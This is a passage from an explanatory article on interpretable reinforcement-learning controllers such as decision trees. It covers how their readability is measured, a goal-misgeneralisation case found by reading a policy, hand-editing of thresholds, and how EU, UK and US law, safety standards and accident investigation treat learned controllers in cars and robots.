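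Kohler and colleagues then found that a more readable policy often doesn't have to earn less reward. On Lunar Lander, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward, and a small MLP offered the best combination of reward and simplicity. On the video game Pong, a tree offered the best combination. Both the simplest policies and those above a certain complexity failed to solve Pong, so Kohler and colleagues conclude that the game requires a minimum level of interpretability. They suggest that simplicity may help a policy to generalise. Another possible explanation is that larger students were harder to train by imitation.

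The number of inputs mattered most for how simple a good policy could be. Some fairly simple policies solved HalfCheetah, which has 17 inputs, but none of the distilled policies solved the game Seaquest, which has 180. However, the thresholds for solving some of the robot tasks were low. Kohler and colleagues lowered several that they considered too strict, and for HalfCheetah they required a return of 3,000. The neural teacher that Ringer and Tokic used on this task scored almost three times as much, so a policy can pass the threshold and still lose most of the performance that a network could provide.

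A more basic weakness of the measures is that what is easy for a processor can be hard for a person. Multiplying $-30.83$ by $0.02$ takes a processor hardly any longer than comparing two numbers, but most people would use a calculator. The size measure can also rate a program as less interpretable when it has become easier to understand. In the unfolded program, the car's velocity appears as `s[1]`, and replacing this with `velocity` would make the program clearer but also longer.

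Neither measure shows whether a reader understands the idea behind a policy. The three scores above are quick to compute and take up little space, but a reader has to do some work to see that they mostly push the car in the direction it is already moving. A tree with a single test on velocity would make this obvious.

To validate their measures, Kohler and colleagues checked that the measures lead to conclusions similar to those of user studies, and that MLPs with higher values on them take longer to verify. The second check compares one measure of computation with another. Showing that the measures predict human performance would require giving people the same unfolded policies and comparing the measures' ranking with the ranking by human performance.

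### A fault found by reading

The best example of a reader learning something useful comes from Marton and colleagues. They trained SYMPOL on DistShift, a small grid world in which an agent must walk around lava to reach a goal square. The agent sees a three-by-three window of squares, and each test in the tree checks whether a particular object is on a particular square. In training, the goal was always in the top right corner and the lava never moved.

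The tree solved the task with an average score of 0.939, close to the MLP's 0.951, so the results showed no sign of a problem. When Marton and colleagues read the tree, they found that it kept an empty square on the agent's left, which amounts to following the wall, and avoided stepping into lava. It had not learned to look for the goal, and reached it only because the wall happens to lead there in this layout.

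This kind of failure is called goal misgeneralisation. The agent learns to walk and avoid lava, but uses these skills to pursue a goal its designers didn't intend. Training rewards can't reveal this as long as the intended goal would lead to the same behaviour.

Marton and colleagues confirmed the diagnosis by moving the goal and the lava, which left the agent stuck. They then trained a new tree on layouts with random positions, and the agent solved these by recognising the goal and walking into it. The new tree was still readable, so they could also check that it tested for the goal.

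Reading the policy therefore gave them a specific hypothesis about what was wrong. A simple test confirmed it, and new training data fixed the problem. Silva and colleagues' wildfire tree, which never sent a drone south or east, had a similar fault. In both cases the missing behaviour was obvious because the actions and inputs had plain names such as "south" or "lava".

Still, this was an easy case. The designers of DistShift built it to expose misgeneralisation, so Marton and colleagues knew what sort of fault to look for. They note that opaque policies failed in the same way and argue that finding the fault without a readable tree would take external methods or complex test cases, but in this grid moving the goal a few squares is enough to reveal it. Reading the policy would be more valuable in a task where nobody knows which of many conditions to vary, but such a task would probably also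 need a larger tree, which would be harder to read. A stronger test would give trees with and without a hidden fault to people who had not trained them, then count how many faults they found and how many they reported that weren't there.

### Editing a policy by hand

Someone who finds a fault may be able to fix it by editing a threshold, without training the policy again. Paleja and colleagues list threshold editing among the uses of their Lunar Lander tree, although they did not test it. In the car's four-leaf tree with constant leaves, an engineer who thinks the car brakes too late could raise the root's threshold from 25 to 35 metres. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the car would then brake at 3 metres per second squared instead of accelerating at 1.

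The engineer also knows that the edit can change the tree's action only at gaps between 25 and 35 metres. Repeating the output checks from the previous section takes moments. By contrast, changing one weight in an MLP can affect the action in a large part of the state space.

The edit's effect on a whole drive is harder to foresee. The car will now reach different combinations of speed and gap, and the other numbers in the tree came from training with the old threshold. The car may brake hard at 34 metres, fall back to 36, speed up again and repeat the cycle. Each action follows from the tree, but the reader has to combine the tree with the physics to predict the oscillation.

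One safeguard after editing a controller is to repeat the closed-loop proof, as Bastani and colleagues did with their repaired Pong tree. Without a proof, the edited controller needs at least the same tests as a new one.

### Starting from plain instructions

People can also influence a tree before training starts. Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning*, let people without technical training describe a policy in their own words:

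1. A person writes instructions, for example on when a taxi should wait in the village for a passenger and when it should drive to the city.
2. A neural network translates the text into a decision tree, using a fixed list of possible tests and actions.
3. The tree becomes a soft decision tree with the same structure, and PPO improves it.
4. The old procedure hardens the improved tree, and the person sees the result as a tree or as text generated from a template.

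To train the translator, Tambwekar and colleagues collected 400 policies from online workers. Each worker filled in a tree with fifteen empty fields and then described it in words. The translator reproduced the whole tree correctly for 87% of descriptions in a taxi task and 81% in a highway task, so about one in five people describing a highway policy would start from a tree with at least one mistake. A simpler model that also generated trees branch by branch was almost as accurate, at 86% and 80%. A model that wrote the tree out as an ordinary sequence reached 75% and 60%.

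These figures may be optimistic for real users. The workers had built a tree from the permitted tests before they wrote anything, so their descriptions probably followed its structure. Someone who starts with a written description might leave out a case or mention a condition that isn't among the permitted tests.

Tambwekar and colleagues report that policies which started from these trees did significantly better after training than the baselines in both tasks. But the final policy may no longer follow the person's instructions, because PPO can change any test if that raises the reward, which is the purpose of the third step. Hardening can then change the behaviour again, so the tree described in the final explanation may drive differently from the one PPO trained.

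Tambwekar and colleagues also compared explanations written as trees, ordinary language and programs on how well people could apply them and how much people liked them. The results favoured offering both trees and language ($p<0.05$), and they conclude that explanations should be adapted to the user. The ICCT study found no significant difference between a tree and its text version, which is consistent with neither form being better for everyone.

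### Size, names and units

Neither of the two calculation studies varied the size of the tree, so they don't show how large a tree can get before people can no longer follow it. Paleja and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between depth, sparsity and interpretability is unclear, which leaves designers to guess how large a tree can be. Paleja and colleagues expect difficult tasks to need larger trees, which lay users may struggle with but experts can still verify and read in parts. A reader can explain a single decision from one part of the tree, but has to check every leaf to establish that a behaviour, such as the search for a goal, is missing. Pruning a tree helps here only if the smaller tree still controls the machine well.

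The inputs also need meaningful names. *ReShap* (2026) describes a human study whose four questions refer to a decision tree with numbered features. In one question, Feature 2 is 6909.615, Feature 4 is 2007.798 and Feature 12 is 15111.683. A careful participant could still find the right leaf, but could not recognise a fault like the wall-following in DistShift.

Even when a tree's inputs are clear, its numerical output can be hard to understand. Paleja and colleagues note that lay users may not be able to interpret a raw control output, such as a steering angle, and that it may need further processing. A passenger can follow the tests that lead to an acceleration of $-3$ metres per second squared and still not know whether that is gentle or alarming. The designers could translate it into "brakes firmly", but someone has to decide which accelerations count as firm, and a label that covers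 everything from $-2$ to $-4$ hides differences that could determine whether the car stops in time.

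## What law and safety standards ask of a learned controller

Engineers have good reasons to want a controller they can read, check and edit, but papers on readable policies often go further and claim that regulated industries require one. Paleja and colleagues write that a lack of interpretability limits the use of neural policies in legally regulated domains, and that transparent models are necessary for deploying autonomous vehicles. They expect such models to help insurers, police, developers and passengers understand how a vehicle makes decisions.

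A person disadvantaged by an automated decision may want an explanation. A robot's operator needs to know when to intervene. An approval authority needs evidence of safety before the machine goes on sale, and an investigator needs evidence of what it did just before an accident. The main EU, UK and US rules for cars and robots treat these needs separately, and none requires a readable controller outright.

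### Which EU rules cover which machine

The EU's AI Act applies to systems that infer from their input how to generate outputs, a definition that artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2* reproduces. A tree trained by reinforcement learning probably meets this definition, as a neural network does, because nobody wrote the tree's rules by hand.

The Act's strictest requirements are for high-risk systems. Under *Article 6*, a product's AI is high-risk if it is a safety component of the product, or the product itself, and the product needs a conformity assessment by an independent body. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* gives lane assistance as an example of a safety component because it could cause a collision by steering unexpectedly, even if the manufacturer sells it as a convenience. A policy that sets a car's acceleration is a safety component for the same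 reason.

Even so, the Act's technical requirements do not apply directly to cars. They apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A of its Annex I, such as lifts and medical devices. Section B lists the laws on road vehicles, trains and aircraft, and the Act mainly obliges the Commission to take its requirements into account when writing technical rules under those laws. A car manufacturer therefore has no direct duty under the Act to make its controller transparent.

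The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the Act and delayed the high-risk requirements, partly because the technical standards were late. It also moved machinery, including factory robots, from Section A to Section B. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), the changes took effect on 27 July 2026 and make the Machinery Regulation the main framework for AI that performs a safety function in a machine.

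| Use of the learned controller | Source of the AI requirements | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Managing road traffic or electricity supply | AI Act, directly | 2 December 2027 |
| Lift doors or a surgical robot | AI Act, directly | 2 August 2028 |
| Factory robot | Machinery Regulation, after amendment by the Commission | by 2 August 2028 |
| Passenger car | Vehicle approval law | no fixed date |

The table assumes that each controller counts as high-risk. For machinery, the Commission must add requirements that reflect the AI Act's rules, including those on documentation, logs, transparency, human oversight and robustness. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, so factory robots will have to meet its existing safety requirements for up to a year and a half before the new ones on AI apply.

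Systems that the AI Act covers directly also get a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sold even one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A neural controller already in a lift could stay there. The rule gives little incentive to replace it with a decision tree, since that might count as a significant change and make the new requirements apply to that lift.

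The European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* requires third-party assessment for safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches". A controller whose parameters are fixed after training doesn't evolve in the ordinary sense, but Intertek (2025), a testing company, argues that most machine-learning components will count because their complex behaviour evolved during training. This interpretation isn't a ruling, and testing companies earn money from assessments. Readability makes no difference under either interpretation. If Intertek is right, a fixed tree and a fixed network would both need third-party assessment. That would also meet the second condition for high-risk AI, so the interpretation could decide whether the new AI requirements apply at all.

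### Explanations for the people affected

*Article 86* of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses a high-risk system to make a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. But the right covers only the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring. It also excludes one entry on that list, which the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* describes as safety components in road traffic, digital infrastructure and utilities. A pedestrian hit by a self-driving car therefore can't use Article 86 to demand an explanation of its braking.

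An AlgoSoc article argues that this right is overshadowed by an older one in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts fully automated decisions that significantly affect people, and Article 15 entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

The Court of Justice of the EU clarified this phrase in February 2025, in case C-203/22. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. A complex mathematical formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company claims that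 the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the authority or court, which weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

So the ruling doesn't require a readable model, and printing one out might not satisfy it. A formula like the one Guo and colleagues' method found for the Hopper robot would explain very little to a customer. A company with a neural network can change one input, run the network again and report the new result. With a small tree, it is easier to find and check the smallest change that leads to a different leaf, so a readable model can help a company comply with the GDPR.

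Few motor commands fall under these rules. Braking for an obstacle is not normally a decision about a person based on their personal data. Automatically cancelling someone's insurance because of their driving records would be a much clearer case.

### Information for operators

*Article 13* of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions must state the intended purpose, the tested accuracy and robustness, and the foreseeable circumstances that create risks. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that explains its output, but only "where applicable", which implies that not every system has to provide such information.

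Under *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice unexpected behaviour, interpret its output, override it and stop it safely. The article gives "the interpretation tools and methods available" as an example of what can help them, which suggests that a manufacturer may combine an opaque model with separate tools, despite Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanations. *Recital 72* presents transparency as a response to the opacity and complexity of certain systems, so the legislators knew about opacity and chose not to ban opaque models.

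These articles suit a system that makes recommendations better than one that controls a motor. An employee can compare a suggested loan decision with the application before acting on it, but nobody can review a door controller's commands ten times a second, even if each comes from a four-leaf decision tree. The operator needs a stop button that works and needs to know when the controller is outside the conditions it was tested for, which testing and monitoring can show. Both needs can be met whether or not the controller is interpretable.

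The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* of the European Parliament and Council (2023), comes closer to requiring a readable policy. Under Annex III, a machine with self-evolving behaviour that operates with some autonomy must, where relevant, communicate its planned actions, "such as what it is going to do and why", to operators in a way they can understand.

A tree can truthfully explain why a robot acted. If a robot arm slows down because a test found a person within a metre, the screen can display that test. A neural policy could offer only a post-hoc explanation. But the tree explains only the next command, and an operator probably wants to know that the arm is about to fetch a box from the second shelf. A conventional planner could choose the shelf and announce it truthfully while a neural policy moves the joints. The regulation therefore favours readable decisions at the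 level where the machine plans, which may not be the level of motor commands. It is unclear how much operators would understand, since user studies have mostly tested single calculations.

### Evidence for approval

Article 11 of the AI Act requires technical documentation that lets authorities assess whether a high-risk system complies. Under *Annex IV*, the documentation must describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and their rationale, what the system is designed to optimise, and the relevance of its different parameters. For a controller trained by reinforcement learning, this would include the reward.

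If the controller is a small decision tree, the manufacturer can include the whole policy in the documentation. For a network, the manufacturer can describe the inputs, architecture, training and reward, and add tests of how strongly each input affects the action. The Act doesn't require an account of every weight, but the manufacturer must record any trade-offs in the technical solutions chosen to comply with it. Choosing a network over a readable policy that performs similarly is arguably such a trade-off. The manufacturer could justify that choice more easily with a clear performance gap, like the sparse ICCT's on Lunar Lander, than with one within the noise.

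Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity over the system's whole life. These are properties of behaviour, so a manufacturer can show them through tests. Backup systems can also count towards robustness. A proof covering every output of a small tree would be unusually strong evidence, but the article doesn't require one.

The Omnibus also created a list of codes showing which technologies an assessment body is competent to examine. The list has one code for rule-based expert systems and several for machine-learning systems, including one for systems that learn from their environment, but none for readable models. A finished SYMPOL tree looks like an expert system, but its tests were learned from rewards, so it probably belongs under the machine-learning codes.

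Approval rules for cars concentrate on what the vehicle does. UN Regulation No. 157, for example, covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver steering. If another car cuts in after being visible for long enough, the system must avoid a collision whenever

$$\mathrm{TTC}>\frac{v_{\text{rel}}}{2\times6}+0.35.$$

Here TTC is the time in seconds until the cars would collide at their current speeds, and $v_{\text{rel}}$ is the difference between those speeds in metres per second. Braking at 6 metres per second squared closes the gap by $v_{\text{rel}}^2/12$ metres before the speeds match, and dividing this distance by $v_{\text{rel}}$ gives the first term. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay. If the other car is 10 metres per second slower, the threshold is $0.83+0.35=1.18$ seconds. An inspector can test this on a track without knowing whether the controller is a tree or a network.

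Track tests cover few situations, so the regulation also requires the manufacturer to document its control strategies and hazard analysis and to let auditors examine them. EU Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, also combines tests and audits, and adds in-service reporting. The UN's vehicle forum has drafted a wider regulation on automated driving, based on a safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management, tests, and in-service monitoring. A readable controller can make an audit quicker, but an auditor can also work from documents, simulations and test results.

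The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 allows the government to authorise a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles under the Act must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Because this standard concerns how the vehicle drives, it leaves the manufacturer free to choose the type of model.

The US does not require federal approval before a vehicle is sold. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. The standards mostly concern equipment and crash protection, so a manufacturer can certify a vehicle without showing anyone how its driving policy works.

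### Safety arguments in technical standards

Laws often leave technical details to standards, which are usually voluntary. In the EU, a product that follows an officially referenced standard is legally presumed to comply. The Omnibus allows machine makers to rely on the AI Act's standards until equivalent ones exist for machinery.

The central document in most of these standards is a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, with evidence for each claim. The standards differ in the hazards they cover.

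| Standard | Scope | What the manufacturer has to show | Possible benefit of a readable controller |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Faults in vehicle electronics and software | That safety measures control the hazards a malfunction could cause | Reviews and tests of individual branches |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards in vehicles that work as designed | That the remaining risk from known and unknown situations is acceptable | Finding unsuitable thresholds or missing rules |
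| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | That requirements, data, tests and monitoring support the safety of the AI component | More direct evidence about its behaviour |
| UL 4600 | Autonomous products | A complete safety case that an independent assessor can challenge | Claims that are easier to check |
| ISO 10218 | Industrial robots | That protective measures reduce the risks found in a risk assessment | Small if a separate system limits the robot |

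Ordinary software methods fit trees better than networks, as ISO 26262 illustrates. For the more critical functions, the standard recommends measuring branch coverage, the share of a program's yes-or-no branches that tests have used. The car's four-leaf tree needs four tests for full coverage, one for each leaf. A network with smooth units performs the same multiplications in every state, so a single test can run all of its code. Full coverage is therefore almost no evidence of how a network behaves, and the manufacturer needs other evidence, such as a large set of test scenarios. Four tests don't prove that the tree's thresholds are right, but an engineer can connect each test to a rule.

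A poorly chosen braking threshold usually falls under ISO 21448, because nothing has broken but the design is unsafe in some traffic. The standard requires a search for the conditions that trigger such behaviour, including ones nobody has thought of yet. Reading the learned policy helped Marton and colleagues find that their agent followed a wall instead of looking for its goal. But if a tree's only inputs are speed and gap, reading it will not reveal that low sun can blind the camera.

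Robot standards often make the motion policy less important by adding a separate protective system. Suppose a monitor stops a robot arm whenever a person comes too close. The arm moves towards the person at speed $v_r$, and the monitor needs a time $T_r$ to react. The arm then takes a time $T_s$ to stop and travels a distance $d_s$ while stopping. If the person walks towards it at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption in safety standards, the monitor has to act at a distance of at least

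$$S=1.6\,(T_r+T_s)+v_rT_r+d_s.$$

With $v_r=1$ metre per second, $T_r=0.1$ seconds, $T_s=0.4$ seconds and $d_s=0.2$ metres, the distance is 1.1 metres, plus allowances for measurement error and a person's reach. A reliable monitor stops the robot arm whatever the policy commands, so an opaque policy does not weaken this part of the safety case.

However, the monitor itself may be opaque. Under the Commission's guidance, safety components include a vision system that detects a person in a robot cell and triggers a stop. If that system is a neural network, the safety case depends on the network, and replacing the motion policy with a tree does not improve this protection.

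### Evidence after an accident

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to keep automatic logs that help identify risks and monitor operation, but it sets detailed minimum contents only for certain biometric systems. The Machinery Regulation requires machines with self-evolving behaviour to record data on the "safety related decision-making process" of their safety software and to keep it for a year. For a tree, this record could be the path to the active leaf. For a network, a log of inputs, outputs and software version should be enough to reproduce each decision, but the regulation doesn't make clear whether such a log meets the requirement.

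Vehicle recorders store less about decisions. Under UN Regulation No. 157, a recorder must log when the automated system switched on or off, prompted the driver to take over, or began an emergency manoeuvre. In December 2024, NHTSA adopted a rule that extends the pre-crash record in US event data recorders from five seconds to 20 and raises the sampling rate from two to ten samples a second. These recorders store values such as speed and brake use but don't have to store the gap that the policy received, so their data can show that a car braked late but not whether its controller had the right information.

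Since 2021, a standing order from NHTSA has also required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving, the most serious within five days under the 2025 version. The reports describe the crash, not the model's reasoning. In the UK, the 2024 Act provides for inspectors who investigate incidents to prevent new ones, not to assign blame. The Act also makes it an offence for companies to withhold certain safety information from the authorities. A company with an opaque controller can fulfil all of these duties, since they concern records and honesty.

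Liability law makes opaque models riskier for manufacturers. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, treats software as a product and covers products sold after 9 December 2026. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link. But once they have made a plausible case, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and, if the effort is proportionate, to present it in an easily understandable form. If the manufacturer does not disclose the evidence, the court presumes the product was defective.

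A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if, despite the disclosure, the claimant faces excessive difficulty in proving them, in particular because of technical complexity, and shows that the defect or link is likely. The manufacturer can rebut the presumption. Excessive difficulty is easier to show when the controller is a large network, so a company that can't explain its controller may have to prove that the product was safe.

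This favours a readable controller, but readability can also help the claimant. The manufacturer can use a sound tree to rebut the presumption, but if the tree contains a bad threshold, the claimant can point to it and may not need the presumption at all. A readable policy therefore benefits a manufacturer most when it expects to find no faults. A manufacturer that fears there are faults may prefer an opaque policy, although disclosed test results could still reveal them.

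### A car that brakes too late

Suppose the car controlled by the four-leaf tree with constant leaves approaches a stationary lorry at 20 metres per second. It starts braking when the gap reaches 25 metres. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, it would need 67 metres to stop, so it hits the lorry at about 16 metres per second.

The log shows that at a measured gap of 30 metres the root sent the state to the long-gap branch, where the tree chose to accelerate at 1 because the speed was below 25. Investigators can therefore see which rule was wrong. They can also work out that moving the root's threshold to 67 metres would not have prevented the collision. The tree switches to its gentler braking of 1 once the speed falls below 15, so the car would still have hit the lorry at about 12 metres per second. This switch is a second fault in the tree, one that was never active in the accident.

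Now suppose a neural policy had driven the car in the same way. If the log contains the network's inputs and outputs, it also shows a gap of 30 metres and a command to accelerate, which establishes that the controller received the right gap and output the wrong action. Investigators can then run the saved network at other gaps to find where braking begins. Because the network has only two inputs, they could test every combination of whole-number gaps up to 100 metres and speeds up to 30 metres per second in 3,131 runs, which would take a computer very little time.

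The I-94 policy has 19 inputs, so even ten levels per input would give $10^{19}$ combinations. Investigators could test situations close to the accident, but they couldn't list every other situation in which the network brakes too late, as they could with a small tree. With either controller, they would need the reward, the training scenarios and the test records to learn why training produced the fault.

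The inputs are the essential part of the log, because anyone who has them and the saved tree can recompute the path. In a hypothetical second accident, the detector misses the lorry and reports 100 metres of free road until the lorry is 15 metres away. When the true gap is 30 metres, the tree takes the long-gap branch and accelerates, following the same path as in the first accident, but this time it is applying its rule to a false measurement. An investigator with only the logged paths could not tell the two accidents apart at that moment.

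To tell them apart, investigators need the measured gap and an independent record of the real one, such as camera images or marks on the road. To explain the second accident, they also have to find out why the detector missed the lorry. In most cars, the detector is a large neural network that works on images, and a readable controller doesn't make the detector easier to understand. Investigators can rerun the detector on the stored images and vary the light or the lorry's colour, but any explanation they reach this way is post-hoc.

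Separating a detector fault from a controller fault requires the car to calculate a gap and log it, but it doesn't require a readable controller either. A neural policy that receives the gap from a separate detector allows this, whereas a single network that turns camera images directly into acceleration may never calculate a gap to log.
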